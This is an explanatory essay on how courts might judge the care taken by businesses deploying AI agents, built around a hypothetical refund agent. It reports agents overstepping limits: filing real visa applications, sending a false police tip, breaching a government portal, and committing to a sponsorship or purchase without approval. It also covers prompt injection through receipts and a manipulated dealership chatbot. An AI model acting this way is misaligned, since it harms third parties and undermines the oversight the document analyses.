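Slower growth might not have prevented this accident, which involved a single car and an unusual chain of events. But a gate cannot work if the person in charge of it sees only part of the evidence. The marketplace would have the same problem if its product team decided which incidents to report to the person who can stop the agent.

The response was narrower in a more recent case. Waymo paused its freeway rides in May 2026 and filed a recall report describing more than a dozen incursions into closed construction zones, then resumed the rides later in the year. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that three Waymo cars entered a closed section of Route 101 on November 5, and that six days later the DMV barred the company's driverless cars from California's freeways. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all five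 areas where it offered them, including three outside California. It can still carry passengers on city streets and test on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel.

To return, Waymo has to show that its system reliably detects and responds to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The company called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and reports far fewer serious crashes than human drivers have. That may well be true, but a good average record is a weak defense when the system has a known failure on one type of task. A deployer whose agent repeats a failure after a pause will have to explain why it thought the first fix had worked.

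### The staged release of Claude Mythos

AI developers now stage some of their releases too. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security weaknesses, and restricted access to it through Project Glasswing, according to Fortune (2026). AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) says only organizations on an approved list could use it there. Companies critical to the internet and maintainers of open-source software had priority. Anthropic later extended the program to about 150 more organizations.

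On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards against misuse, to the general public and gave Mythos 5 to the vetted partners. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that less than three months earlier, the company had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for such a model. As of December 2026, Anthropic still divides access by user and by capability. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable's safeguards block or limit its work in risky areas, and only vetted security and life-science organizations can use Mythos.

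The staged release was a sensible way to give defenders time to fix their software before attackers had similar tools. It is weak evidence about a refund agent, because the security teams were not using the model to issue refunds to strangers. A marketplace that builds its agent on Fable 5.2 can cite the staged release as one reason for choosing the model, but it still has to stage its own agent. Expert users can also have accidents, as UK AISI did with Mythos 5 in July.

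### People who did not agree to the risk

Volunteers in a clinical trial normally give informed consent. The sellers whose refunds the agent handles in its first month may not know about it, and the pedestrian in San Francisco had not consented. It seems unfair for a few people to bear the risk so that the deployer can learn.

A full launch would be worse in this respect, since it exposes everyone without their consent and with less known about the danger. But the objection is a good reason to treat the first users well. The marketplace could tell sellers about the stage and promise to repay any loss that the agent causes. For a stage of 2,000 refunds, the promise would be expected to cost at most about $1,200, so refusing to make it would look rather careless. The marketplace could also let sellers opt out, although the stage would become less representative if the sellers most exposed to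 fraud all left.

California takes a similar approach with cars. Before deployment, a manufacturer must notify local authorities of the roads and hours it plans to use and show that it can pay damages. Meeting these requirements is still not the same as getting consent, and money cannot undo a serious injury. The marketplace can fully compensate its sellers, so it can answer the objection much better than a robotaxi company can.

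### Rare and delayed harms

Small stages often miss rare harms. If the refund agent does something harmful once in 10,000 tasks, a stage of 2,000 tasks has only an 18% chance of revealing it, yet the harm would happen about 20 times a month in full use. Drug trials have the same weakness. A side effect that affects one patient in 10,000 has about a 26% chance of appearing in a trial of 3,000.

Some harms also take longer to appear than the stage lasts. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after approval, when a long trial found more heart attacks and strokes among people who had taken it for over 18 months. A marketplace whose sellers have 30 days to dispute a refund should count a refund as undisputed only after those 30 days. Fraud may also come late, because a fraudster will rarely meet an agent that handles 1% of requests and has little reason to study it. Red-teamers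 should therefore attack the agent during the early stages and again as its share of requests grows.

Staging cannot replace monitoring, which should continue after the last stage. Drug companies and regulators likewise continue to collect reports of side effects after approval. If a harm would be rare and disastrous, no practical stage is large enough to rule it out. The deployer then has to limit the agent so that it cannot cause the harm, or leave the task to people.

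## How to judge monitoring, human approval and incident response

Once the refund agent handles every request, the marketplace depends on monitoring to notice when something goes wrong. Monitoring is evidence of care only if it could have caught the harm in time and someone would have acted on the alarm. A judge should therefore ask how quickly the deployer noticed earlier failures and how its staff responded.

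Even a leading developer can take months to notice what its AI agents have done. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that Anthropic was testing on a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May 2026 and 19 in August. In July, another Anthropic test sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic discovered these incidents only in late September, and told the State Department and the police in early October.

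For a deployer, such delays can cost more than the original mistake. Suppose an update makes the refund agent pay 50 wrong refunds a day, each for $200. Sellers lose $10,000 if the marketplace notices after a day and $600,000 if it takes two months.

### What the logs must hold

Suppose the agent refunds $180 to the wrong person in March and the seller complains in May. To reconstruct what happened, the marketplace needs the customer's message and receipt exactly as the agent received them. It also needs to know which model, instructions, refund policy and permissions were in force on the day of the refund. The log should list every use of a tool in order, with the time, the data the agent sent and the reply it got. If an employee approved the refund, the log should record who approved it, when, and what was on their screen.

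Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes four questions that a court could answer from such a log:

- Did a person give the agent an overall objective?
- Does a chain of steps connect that objective to the harmful act?
- Was the act within the agent's permissions?
- Did the agent cross a high-risk boundary without asking anyone to confirm?

For the $180 refund, the first three answers may well be yes. The agent was doing its job with the powers it had, so the court would ask why the payment system let it pay anyone except the buyer. If no chain of steps connects the objective to the act, Yao would hold the developer strictly liable for building an agent that could drift so far from its objective without checking with anyone. That is a proposal, not current law, but under any rule the questions help show which precaution failed.

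Many logs also contain the agent's written reasoning, which can provide leads. But what the agent read and did is better evidence, especially because some newer models are harder to monitor.

A log is also weak evidence if the agent, or an engineer hiding a mistake, could have edited it. One remedy is to give each entry a short code that a program calculates from that entry and the previous code. If someone later changes an entry, the codes from that point on no longer match. An insider with full access could recalculate all the codes, so the marketplace should regularly send the latest one to another company.

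### How long to keep them

Most negligence claims in England expire after six years, and personal injury claims in California usually expire after two. A deployer that deletes its logs after 90 days will have lost its best evidence long before either deadline.

Storage limits rarely justify deleting logs early. If each refund produces 100 kilobytes of logs, six years of them come to about 1.4 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk. Privacy is a better reason to delete, since European data protection law does not allow companies to keep personal data longer than necessary. The marketplace could keep the payment records for the full period and delete customers' messages sooner where nobody has disputed the refund. Once a seller complains, the marketplace should suspend routine deletion of anything related to the complaint.

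### What should follow if logs are missing

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure already covers lost electronic records in American federal courts. It applies if a party should have preserved records for a lawsuit, lost them because it did not take reasonable steps to keep them, and cannot restore or replace them. The court may then order whatever is necessary to cure the damage to the other side's case. It can tell the jury to presume that the records were unfavorable to the party that lost them only if that party intended to deprive the other side of them.

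The rule does little about logs that a deployer never made, or that it deleted on schedule before anyone expected a lawsuit. If the claimant has to prove negligence, the missing logs may even help the deployer. Yao would let courts draw an adverse inference against whoever controlled the logging, or shift the burden of proof to them.

Drawing an inference against the deployer from a missing record seems right when the record is cheap to keep and obviously useful, such as a list of payments and approvals. But the court should limit the inference to the point that the record would have settled. If the marketplace has no record of an approval, the court can infer that nobody approved the refund, but it has no reason to infer that the agent was badly tested. A small deployer that bought an agent whose maker keeps the logs should be able to show that it asked for access to them, preferably in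 the contract.

### The arithmetic of a monitor

Suppose the refund agent commits 20 harmful acts in its 200,000 tasks each month. The marketplace buys a monitor that flags 90% of harmful acts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. This sounds impressive. The monitor catches 18 harmful acts and misses 2, but it also raises about 2,000 false alarms. If p is the share of tasks that are harmful, d the share of those that the monitor catches, and f its false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

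dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

Here that is 0.9%, or about one alarm in 112. If an employee spends five minutes on each alarm, the review takes 168 hours a month, roughly a full-time job.

| Monitor | Harmful acts caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Hours of review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catches 90%, 1% false alarms | 18 | 2,000 | 0.9% | 168 |
| Catches 90%, 0.1% false alarms | 18 | 200 | 8% | 18 |
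| Catches 70%, 0.1% false alarms | 14 | 200 | 7% | 18 |
| Catches 99%, 5% false alarms | 19.8 | 10,000 | 0.2% | 835 |

A careful deployer would not necessarily choose the monitor that catches the most. At $30 an hour, reviewing the first monitor's alarms costs about $5,000 a month and could prevent $36,000 in losses. The last monitor would prevent another $3,600 but cost another $20,000, so Hand's formula does not require it. With a $200 refund cap, the first monitor prevents only $3,600 and costs more than it saves, while the third would prevent $2,800 for about $500.

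These savings assume that the reviewer recognizes every real alarm, which is unlikely when 111 out of 112 are false. A reviewer who recognizes 80% of the real alarms catches about 14 harmful acts instead of 18. The staffing records show whether careful review was possible. If the marketplace set aside 40 hours a month for 2,018 alarms, its reviewer had about 70 seconds for each.

Someone must also act on the alarm before the money leaves. If the marketplace holds each refund for a day but nobody reviews alarms at weekends, a refund the monitor flags on Friday evening may still go out on Saturday. The simplest solution is to keep every flagged refund on hold until someone clears it. About 2,000 honest customers a month, 1% of the total, would then wait a little longer.

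A deployer should be able to explain how it knows that its monitor catches 90% of harmful refunds. It could plant 100 harmful refunds in a copy of the system and count how many the monitor flags. If the monitor flags 90, the true rate for cases like those is probably between about 82% and 95%. The rate for real failures may be lower, because staff who invent test cases tend to think of the obvious ones. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, includes validating monitors among its ten practices. The guidance is mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but it "may also apply to deployers".

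Random audits can find problems that the monitor was not built to notice, but they are poor at finding rare ones. An audit of 1,000 of the month's tasks has only about a 10% chance of including one or more of the 20 harmful acts. For a 95% chance, the marketplace would have to check about 28,000 tasks, which would take more than 2,300 hours. A clean audit of 1,000 tasks is therefore weak evidence that the agent harmed no one that month. It is much better evidence against a common fault, since an error in 1% of tasks would almost certainly show up.

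Sellers check their own balances at no cost to the marketplace, so a good complaints channel may reveal more problems than either method. The agencies' guidance recommends channels for affected outsiders to report incidents. The marketplace should be able to show how long a seller's complaint took to reach someone who could stop the agent.

### Which actions need a person's approval

Deployers can't sensibly have a person approve every action. At one minute each, approving all 200,000 refunds would take more than 3,300 hours and cost $100,000 a month at the same wage, while the 20 harmful acts cost at most $40,000.

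Yao would require confirmation before any action that is irreversible, affects third parties, involves significant money or has legal consequences. The paper describes a man who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. He had authorized the agent to approach people, but nothing in his request suggested a sponsorship of that size.

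Every refund affects a third party, the seller who funds it, so the marketplace has to narrow Yao's list. It might require approval for refunds above $200, a second refund on the same order and any payment it cannot reverse. The payment system has to enforce these rules, because the agent may not follow them. In IMDA's example, the agent knew it was supposed to ask before a high-impact action but went ahead because its user was asleep.

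Deployers may be tempted to switch approvals off when they are busy. Yao accepts that users can knowingly give an agent more autonomy, and that this may make them partly responsible for what follows. But a single permission at setup does little once an agent has been acting for weeks, and it should not cover every later act that is legally significant. If a manager at the marketplace suspends approvals for the holiday sales, the record should show who decided to suspend them, how long the suspension was for and what replaced the approvals.

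### Do people really check?

People tend to trust a machine that is usually right. Htin cites a 2016 experiment in which a robot guided people through a simulated fire. Although the robot had malfunctioned earlier, every participant followed it toward a blocked exit instead of taking a clearly marked safe route. Attention also fades when there is little to do. Before the crash of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182 in 2021, the automatic throttle malfunctioned and the pilots did not check the engine instruments for several minutes.

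A fire drill and a cockpit are very different from a refund desk, so we cannot use these cases to estimate how many bad refunds an employee would approve. But the incentives at the desk favor approving requests without reading them. If 2 of 2,000 requests are harmful, an employee who does this for all of them is right 99.9% of the time and finishes early. A careful employee would also approve nearly all of them, so a high approval rate does not show whether anyone is reading the requests.

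The marketplace can measure how well the approval step works by mixing 20 fake bad requests into each month's queue, with the payments switched off. If the employee rejects 12, the approval step stops roughly 60% of such requests. Although that figure is less flattering than a policy requiring "human oversight", it is far more useful to a judge.

Htin also suggests ways to keep people attentive. A system could make them do part of the work before they see the machine's answer. At the marketplace, the employee might decide how much the customer is owed before seeing what the agent proposed. Htin would train staff on both how the system normally works and how it fails.

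The information an employee sees matters as much as how carefully they review it. If the agent's summary omits that the receipt never opened, an employee who reads only the summary will not know. The approval screen should therefore fetch the receipt and order from the marketplace's own records.

### The overseer who takes the blame

Critics of human oversight argue that it often exists to give the company someone to blame. Htin calls such a person a "liability sponge" and cites the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software had failed to classify the pedestrian correctly, and the safety driver was streaming a television show. Uber settled with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide.

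The driver was clearly at fault for watching television. But Uber had asked the driver to watch the road for hours while the car mostly drove itself, and a company should expect attention to lapse in that job. Htin argues that when the law requires people to do something they cannot reliably do, it practically guarantees that they will breach their duty.

In a civil case, this argument usually helps the claimant. An employer is normally liable for its employees' carelessness at work, so the marketplace gains little by blaming the person who approved the refund. If that person had 70 seconds per case and no view of the receipt, that arrangement is evidence of the marketplace's negligence. Unfair blame is more likely when the overseer is a customer or an outside contractor, because the deployer can more easily present them as the real wrongdoer. A judge should then ask whether the overseer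 had enough time, information and training, and the power to say no.

### Agents that check other agents

Human review is expensive, so a marketplace may have one agent read the receipt, a second decide on the refund and a third check the result. If all three run on the same model, a receipt that fools one may well fool the others. Their instructions may also leave unclear which agent has to check what.

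Having three agents review every refund is a weak defense unless one of them has a specific job, such as comparing the name on the receipt with the name on the order. The deployer should also compare the whole team with a single agent on the same planted cases, because the extra agents may add little or make things worse.

### When something goes wrong

An incident plan should define what counts as an incident. NIST, NSA and CISA use the term "control incident" when an agent seriously oversteps its operator's limits or evades human oversight, and neither the operator nor an attacker told it to. Unauthorized financial transactions are among their examples. If an agent makes a payment because of hidden instructions in a receipt, the payment falls outside the definition, since an attacker directed it. That distinction may help engineers find the cause, but the seller has lost the money either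 way, so the marketplace's plan has to cover both kinds of incident.

The guidance also covers near-misses, which are events that could foreseeably have led to an incident but did not. If the refund cap blocks 40 payments in a month, nobody has lost anything, but the agent has tried to overpay 40 times. A deployer that never reviews blocked payments misses the warnings that are easiest to get.

The first step after a serious alarm is to stop the agent, or at least stop it from issuing the type of refund that went wrong. The person on duty needs the power to do this without a meeting, and clerks must be able to take over the queue. The agencies recommend drills, and a dated record of a drill is good evidence that the stop button works. Staff should save the logs and the agent's memory before anyone changes the system, because a hasty repair can destroy evidence of the cause.

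Next, the marketplace should tell the people affected. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologized and admitted it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. A first notice to sellers can be short, covering only which refunds look wrong, whether the agent has stopped, when they will hear more and whom to call.

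Repair means returning the money and searching the logs for other sellers with the same problem, including those who have not complained. Correction means finding and fixing the underlying cause. The agencies advise verifying and strengthening containment before an agent resumes work. After a significant fix, the agent should also return to an earlier stage of its rollout.

A good response can prevent later losses and makes punitive damages less likely, but it cannot excuse carelessness that already caused a loss. A bad response can create a new claim. If the marketplace learned of the fault on Monday and left the agent running until Friday, it will struggle to defend Thursday's refunds, whatever tests it ran before launch.

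Hoefer notes that a candid incident report may help a plaintiff by showing what failed and what the company knew at the time. In the United States, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence generally stops a plaintiff from using a later safety improvement to prove negligence, but many courts do not extend this protection to the investigation that led to the improvement. The deployer should still write the report, because without one it will find it hard to show that it fixed the right problem.

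### Reporting incidents in the United States

Fischer and Presta found that no US federal law clearly requires companies to report such incidents. After Anthropic's disclosures, the White House's Super Intelligence Force demanded on October 9, 2026 that AI companies "immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and remedy any harm. It called this "not optional" but, as Curi and colleagues point out, did not explain what would happen to a company that refused.

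The demand seems aimed at developers, since it refers to companies and "their models". A marketplace that uses someone else's model to handle refunds could reasonably doubt that the demand applies to it. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports similar uncertainty about whether the builder or the business using a model would be liable for the harm.

By mid-November the task force had apparently softened its approach. It urged federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months so that companies would report incidents voluntarily, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. Such a policy would not stop an injured seller from suing.

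State laws on AI incidents also target developers. California's SB 53 gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Laws in New York and Illinois will set a 72-hour limit from the start of 2027. Fischer and Presta think no agent's escape so far has clearly met the definition of a critical incident in these laws, so a wrong refund would not meet it either. Older laws are more likely to affect a deployer. For example, if the refund agent sends customers' personal details to strangers, data breach laws may require the marketplace to notify those customers.

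Deployers therefore have few specific American rules to follow. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists as subjects for future work both evidence collection and the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users. Until someone settles that division, a deployer should at least agree with its supplier on who contacts whom about an incident, and how quickly.

### Article 26 of the EU AI Act

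The EU has written duties for deployers into law, but they do not apply yet. Article 26 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, covers businesses that use "high-risk" AI systems. These businesses must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system and keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, unless another law says otherwise.

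If a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay, and suspend use of the system. After a serious incident, the deployer must immediately inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. An amending law that entered into force on July 27 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The law firm Cobalt lists recruitment, creditworthiness assessment, education, law enforcement and border control among the uses affected. An agent that screens job applicants is probably high-risk, but an ordinary refund agent probably isn't.

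Even where Article 26 does not apply, a judge could use it as a rough guide to careful monitoring. It mentions training, authority and support, which partly answers Htin's complaint that laws require a human overseer without ensuring that the person can do the job. But it does not limit how many cases one person may oversee, so a deployer could give a well-trained employee 2,000 alarms a month and only 40 hours to read them. Its six-month minimum for keeping logs is also much shorter than the time an injured person usually has to sue.

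## When a deployer may rely on the developer, a certificate or a standard

Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, but following them is careful only if the deployer has good reason to trust whoever wrote them. The marketplace cannot retrain the language model in its refund agent, and its staff would learn almost nothing from looking at the billions of numbers that make up the model. The marketplace therefore has to take some things on trust, and a seller who loses money will argue that it took too much on trust.

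### What a deployer may take on trust

IMDA's working group disagreed about how much to expect of developers. Some members would expect developers only to test for and guard against general risks, such as invented facts, bias, data leaks and vulnerability to hostile prompts, because a developer cannot anticipate every use of its model. Deployers would handle the risks of their own use. Others replied that developers have the most control over the model, so they should build in strong protections and tell everyone else what they need to know.

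Developers publish most of what they tell deployers in system cards, which report the tests they ran on a model before release. A card usually covers the model's capabilities, how easily people can misuse it, whether it behaves as intended and how well its safeguards work. The marketplace can reasonably rely on a card for these matters, since it could not repeat most of the tests. But the developer has never seen the marketplace's payment tool, refund policy or customers, so the card does not cover how the model behaves with them.

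In December 2023, people got a Chevrolet dealership's ChatGPT-powered chatbot to agree to sell a Chevy Tahoe worth about $70,000 for $1 (Haykel, 2025, *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*). The dealership had done little to adapt the chatbot to selling cars. No test of the underlying model could have settled what a dealership's chatbot should be able to promise, but the sales staff would probably have found the problem by haggling with it for an hour.

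A safeguard can fail even against the exact risk it was designed for. OpenAI's Operator bought $31.43 worth of eggs without authorization, although OpenAI had built it, according to Haykel, to ask before irreversible actions such as payments. A deployer can count such a safeguard as one layer of protection, but the deployer's own payment system should still enforce a limit.

A developer's statement deserves trust if it is specific, covers the way the deployer uses the model, and concerns something the deployer could not easily check. "Safe for payments" is too vague, but the marketplace can estimate its risk from a statement like "Version 3.1 obeyed instructions hidden in images in 4 of 1,000 attempts." If fraudsters sent 400 such images a month and were no more skilled than the testers, one or two would succeed. The courts that rejected general assurances about crayons and watches made much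 the same distinction.

The deployer should stop trusting the statement after learning something that contradicts it. If sellers report a series of refunds on forged receipts, the marketplace cannot keep relying on the good results the developer reported for forgeries.

### Contracts with developers

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine advises companies to make their contracts with agent suppliers cover security, logging, notice of incidents and liability. Colorado's new AI law contains a more detailed list. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), developers of certain decision-making systems must give deployers a description of the intended uses and known harmful uses, the categories of training data, the known limitations, and instructions for monitoring and human review. They must also notify deployers of important updates within a reasonable time. The law covers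 decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing, so it probably does not apply to refunds, but the marketplace could ask for the same things by contract. It should add a few that matter for agents:

- Test results for tasks like its own, including failures, with the exact model version and safeguard settings.
- Notice before the model changes, and the right to stay on the old version for, say, 60 days while it retests.
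- Logs that it can export and keep for as long as it might need them in court.
- Prompt warning when the same product causes an incident at another customer.
- Permission to red-team the agent and to show the results to a court or insurer.

A small deployer will often have to accept the supplier's standard terms. It can still choose between suppliers and make up for some of the protections those terms leave out. If the supplier will not announce model changes, for example, the deployer could replay a few hundred old refund requests every night and look for changes in the results. It should keep a record of what it asked for and what the supplier refused.

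The same imbalance lets suppliers shift liability to the companies they supply. IMDA's group noted that a party with more bargaining power can disclaim liability, or warn that agents may behave unexpectedly and leave the next company to accept the risk. If every company in the chain does this, the end user bears the loss.

Software suppliers also commonly cap their liability at about a year's fees. If the marketplace pays its supplier $5,000 a month, the cap would be $60,000. If a faulty update went unnoticed for two months and cost sellers $600,000, as in the earlier example, the supplier would bear at most a tenth of the loss. An indemnity, which is a promise to reimburse the deployer for claims against it, would be better if the supplier can afford to honor it.

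None of these terms shows that the marketplace was careful. A warning that the agent may act unexpectedly can help the seller, because it proves that the marketplace knew of the risk. The marketplace may also try to pass the risk on again through its own terms, by making sellers bear the cost of wrong refunds, but some countries limit such disclaimers by statute. IMDA's group thought that developers should not overstate their agents' reliability and then rely on broad disclaimers. The same should apply to a deployer that advertises "secure automated refunds" to its sellers.

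Colorado's new law restricts this kind of contract for claims of unlawful discrimination. Courts must divide fault between developer and deployer according to how much each was to blame, and a clause that makes one pay for the other's discrimination is generally void. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, advertised or agreed to. This last rule makes sense outside discrimination cases too. A marketplace that gives a payment tool to a product sold only for answering customers' questions has little right to rely on the developer's tests.

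### The tugs without radios

A deployer may also defend itself by showing that it did what everyone else in its industry does. The leading American case on this argument is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), which Judge Hand decided 15 years before *Carroll Towing*.

In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *T.J. Hooper*, were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York. An easterly gale caught them off the New Jersey coast, and two barges sank. A government station had broadcast storm warnings twice a day. If the tugs' masters had heard them, they could have sheltered behind the Delaware Breakwater. The tugs' owner had not supplied radio receivers, and the masters' personal ones were not working.

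In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held a tug owner liable for not supplying radios, even though most tug owners did not supply them either. A receiver was cheap, reasonably reliable if maintained, and obviously useful to a tug towing barges. Hand accepted that reasonable care is usually common care, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must decide what care requires. *Catastrophic Liability*, by Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), cites the case to show that custom cannot override reasonable practice, and argues that voluntary AI standards can therefore influence court decisions even though no regulator enforces them.

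Common practice is still good evidence of care. If hundreds of companies with money at stake have rejected a precaution, it may well be expensive or useless. Under the Restatement (Third), following custom is also evidence of care, but a court may still find negligence.

Industry custom is weaker evidence of due care for AI agents because most of their deployers have had only months to learn from mistakes. Many agent developers hardly test for security, so testing as little as everyone else is poor evidence that a deployer took care. Hand's reasons for requiring a radio are a better guide, and all of them apply to the refund cap. The cap costs almost nothing, works reliably and plainly protects sellers, so a marketplace should have one even if none of its competitors does.

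The case also has a limit that protects deployers, because it concerned radios that were already on sale in 1928 and that some tugs carried. A court should not blame a deployer for omitting a precaution that researchers published a week before the accident and no business had yet tried. It should ask how long the precaution had been available, what it cost at the time and whether anyone had shown that it worked. If three competitors were already using it, that is strong evidence that it was available, affordable and effective.

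The owner of the *Hooper* also let its tugs depend on equipment that belonged to someone else, without checking that it worked. Deployers could easily make the same mistake.

### Legal credit for compliance

Some legislatures have tried to make it easier to predict what counts as due care by giving legal credit to companies that follow a standard. They most often name the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US standards agency NIST published in 2023. It is voluntary and has four parts: govern (decide who is responsible), map (identify the risks), measure (assess them) and manage (act on them). NIST added a profile for generative AI in 2024. The framework does not set a level of acceptable risk, so two companies can follow it and still deploy agents with very different failure rates.

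Texas gives credit for both testing and compliance. Its AI governance act, *H.B. No. 149*, took effect on January 1, 2026, and covers anyone who "develops or deploys" AI in the state. According to the law firm Jackson Walker's *Texas 89th Legislature*, a company is not liable if it discovers a violation through feedback, testing or following state guidelines, or if it substantially complied with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognized framework. The firm presents compliance as a separate route to the defense, but the statute seems to require that the company also find the violation by internal review, in which case compliance alone would not be enough.

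Either way, the defense applies only in cases brought by the state. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that only the attorney general can enforce the act, and only after a company has had 60 days to fix the violation. The act mostly prohibits intentional wrongs, such as using AI to discriminate unlawfully. A seller suing over a refund would not be suing under the act, so the marketplace could not use the defense.

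Colorado initially went further in the General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), which imposed a duty of reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by high-risk AI systems. A deployer that met the law's requirements, including a risk management program and a yearly impact assessment, would have had a rebuttable presumption that it had used reasonable care. The program had to be reasonable given the deployer's size and NIST's framework, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent. A company had a separate defense if it proved that it had found a violation through feedback, red-teaming or internal review, cured it, and otherwise complied with such standards. Both the presumption and the defense applied only when the attorney general sued.

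In May 2026, before any of it took effect, Colorado replaced the law with one that drops the duty of care and the yearly assessments, as ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains. The new law is due to start on January 1, 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) noted in May that a legal challenge by xAI might delay it. The new law requires notices, records and, where commercially reasonable, human review of adverse decisions. It also provides that compliance is no defense under any other law. In *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), Goodwin expects businesses to keep using standards to demonstrate reasonable care anyway, which seems right, since ordinary negligence law still applies.

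Congress is considering a presumption based on certification. Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act (S. 5051) in July 2026. It covers agents that consumers authorize to act for them on large online platforms. Its June discussion draft, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), would require these agents to act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person, keep real-time records and avoid foreseeable harm to their users. Under the draft, a certificate from a body recognized by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would create a rebuttable presumption that the agent's provider had met those duties.

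The FTC would have to consider the certificate in its own proceedings. The draft does not mention private suits, and Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill as introduced leaves open who bears the loss when an agent acts without authorization. The bill would not cover the marketplace's refund agent, because that agent works for the marketplace and not for a consumer.

California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, came closest to a shield against suits by injured people. It proposed that the state approve independent private bodies to verify AI systems. Under an early version, a court would have presumed that a developer had used reasonable care if its system held a certificate from one of these bodies when the injury occurred. The presumption would have applied in suits over personal injury or property damage, but not to a seller's purely financial loss. It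 would have protected developers, not businesses that merely used their products.

| Law or proposal | Who can invoke it | Against whom | Credit for compliance | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Texas AI governance act | Developers and deployers | Attorney general | Defense for violations the company discovers | In force |
| Colorado, 2024 law | Developers and deployers | Attorney general | Presumption of reasonable care; defense for violations found and cured | Replaced before it took effect |
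| Colorado, 2026 law | Nobody | Nobody | None | Due to start in January 2027 |
| AI AGENT Act (June draft) | Certified providers of consumers' agents | FTC | Presumption that the provider met its duties | Bill |
| SB 813 (early version) | Certified developers | People suing over injury or property damage | Presumption of reasonable care | Proposal |

The marketplace could not use any of these against the seller. When a deployer faces a negligence claim, its compliance with a standard is therefore evidence like any other, and the value of that evidence depends on what the standard requires.

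### Singapore's framework as a benchmark

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which IMDA published in January 2026, is one of the few standards written specifically for agents. It is voluntary and free.

The deployer should first assess and limit the risks. It should choose a suitable job for the agent, considering, for example, whether mistakes can be reversed. It should also give the agent only the tools and data the job needs. For the marketplace, this includes the refund cap and the narrow payment credentials.

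People must also remain meaningfully accountable. The deployer should settle who is responsible for what, among its staff and with its suppliers, and decide which actions need a person's approval. It should then test whether the people giving approval catch bad requests, as the marketplace would by planting fake ones in the queue.

Under the third part, technical controls, the deployer should test whether the agent completes its tasks, follows policy and uses its tools correctly, then release it gradually and keep monitoring it. Finally, the deployer should tell users what the agent can do and train employees who work with it. This last part mainly covers people who use the agent, so the marketplace would have to extend it to its sellers, who do not use the agent but bear the losses from its mistakes.

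A judge could use these four parts as a checklist, and a deployer with nothing to show under one of them would have to explain why. But the framework does not specify how many tests to run or how high a cap should be, so a marketplace that ran 50 tests and one that ran 10,000 could both report that they had tested their agents.

### Certainty against box-ticking

Fathom, an organization that promotes independent verification, argues that courts are poorly suited to set standards for AI because judges and juries are not experts and decide what care required only after someone has been hurt. By then the technology has changed so much that the decision may not help the next company. Fathom wants experts to keep the standards up to date and companies to have clear, affordable ways to meet them. Under this approach, which Haykel calls the "carrot," companies accept audits and disclose what they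 do in return for protection from liability.

Certainty matters most to small firms. Suppose a shop's agent handles 2,000 refunds a month and fails at the highest rate that 10,000 clean tests cannot rule out. It would commit 0.6 harmful acts a month. At $2,000 each, these would cost about $14,400 a year, or $1,440 with the refund cap. The shop could not sensibly spend $25,000 on a custom safety assessment. It could follow a free ten-page checklist, and would be much more likely to if a court gave it some credit for doing so.

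A company may satisfy a standard's checklist and stop thinking about its risks. Kierans and colleagues cite research describing how serious safety problems persisted in Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster despite formal compliance. They want NIST's framework to require evidence that a company engaged with its risks, including records of the trade-offs it made and why. Some standards barely address the product itself. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, concerns how a company manages AI, so a certificate under it does not show that any particular agent is safe.

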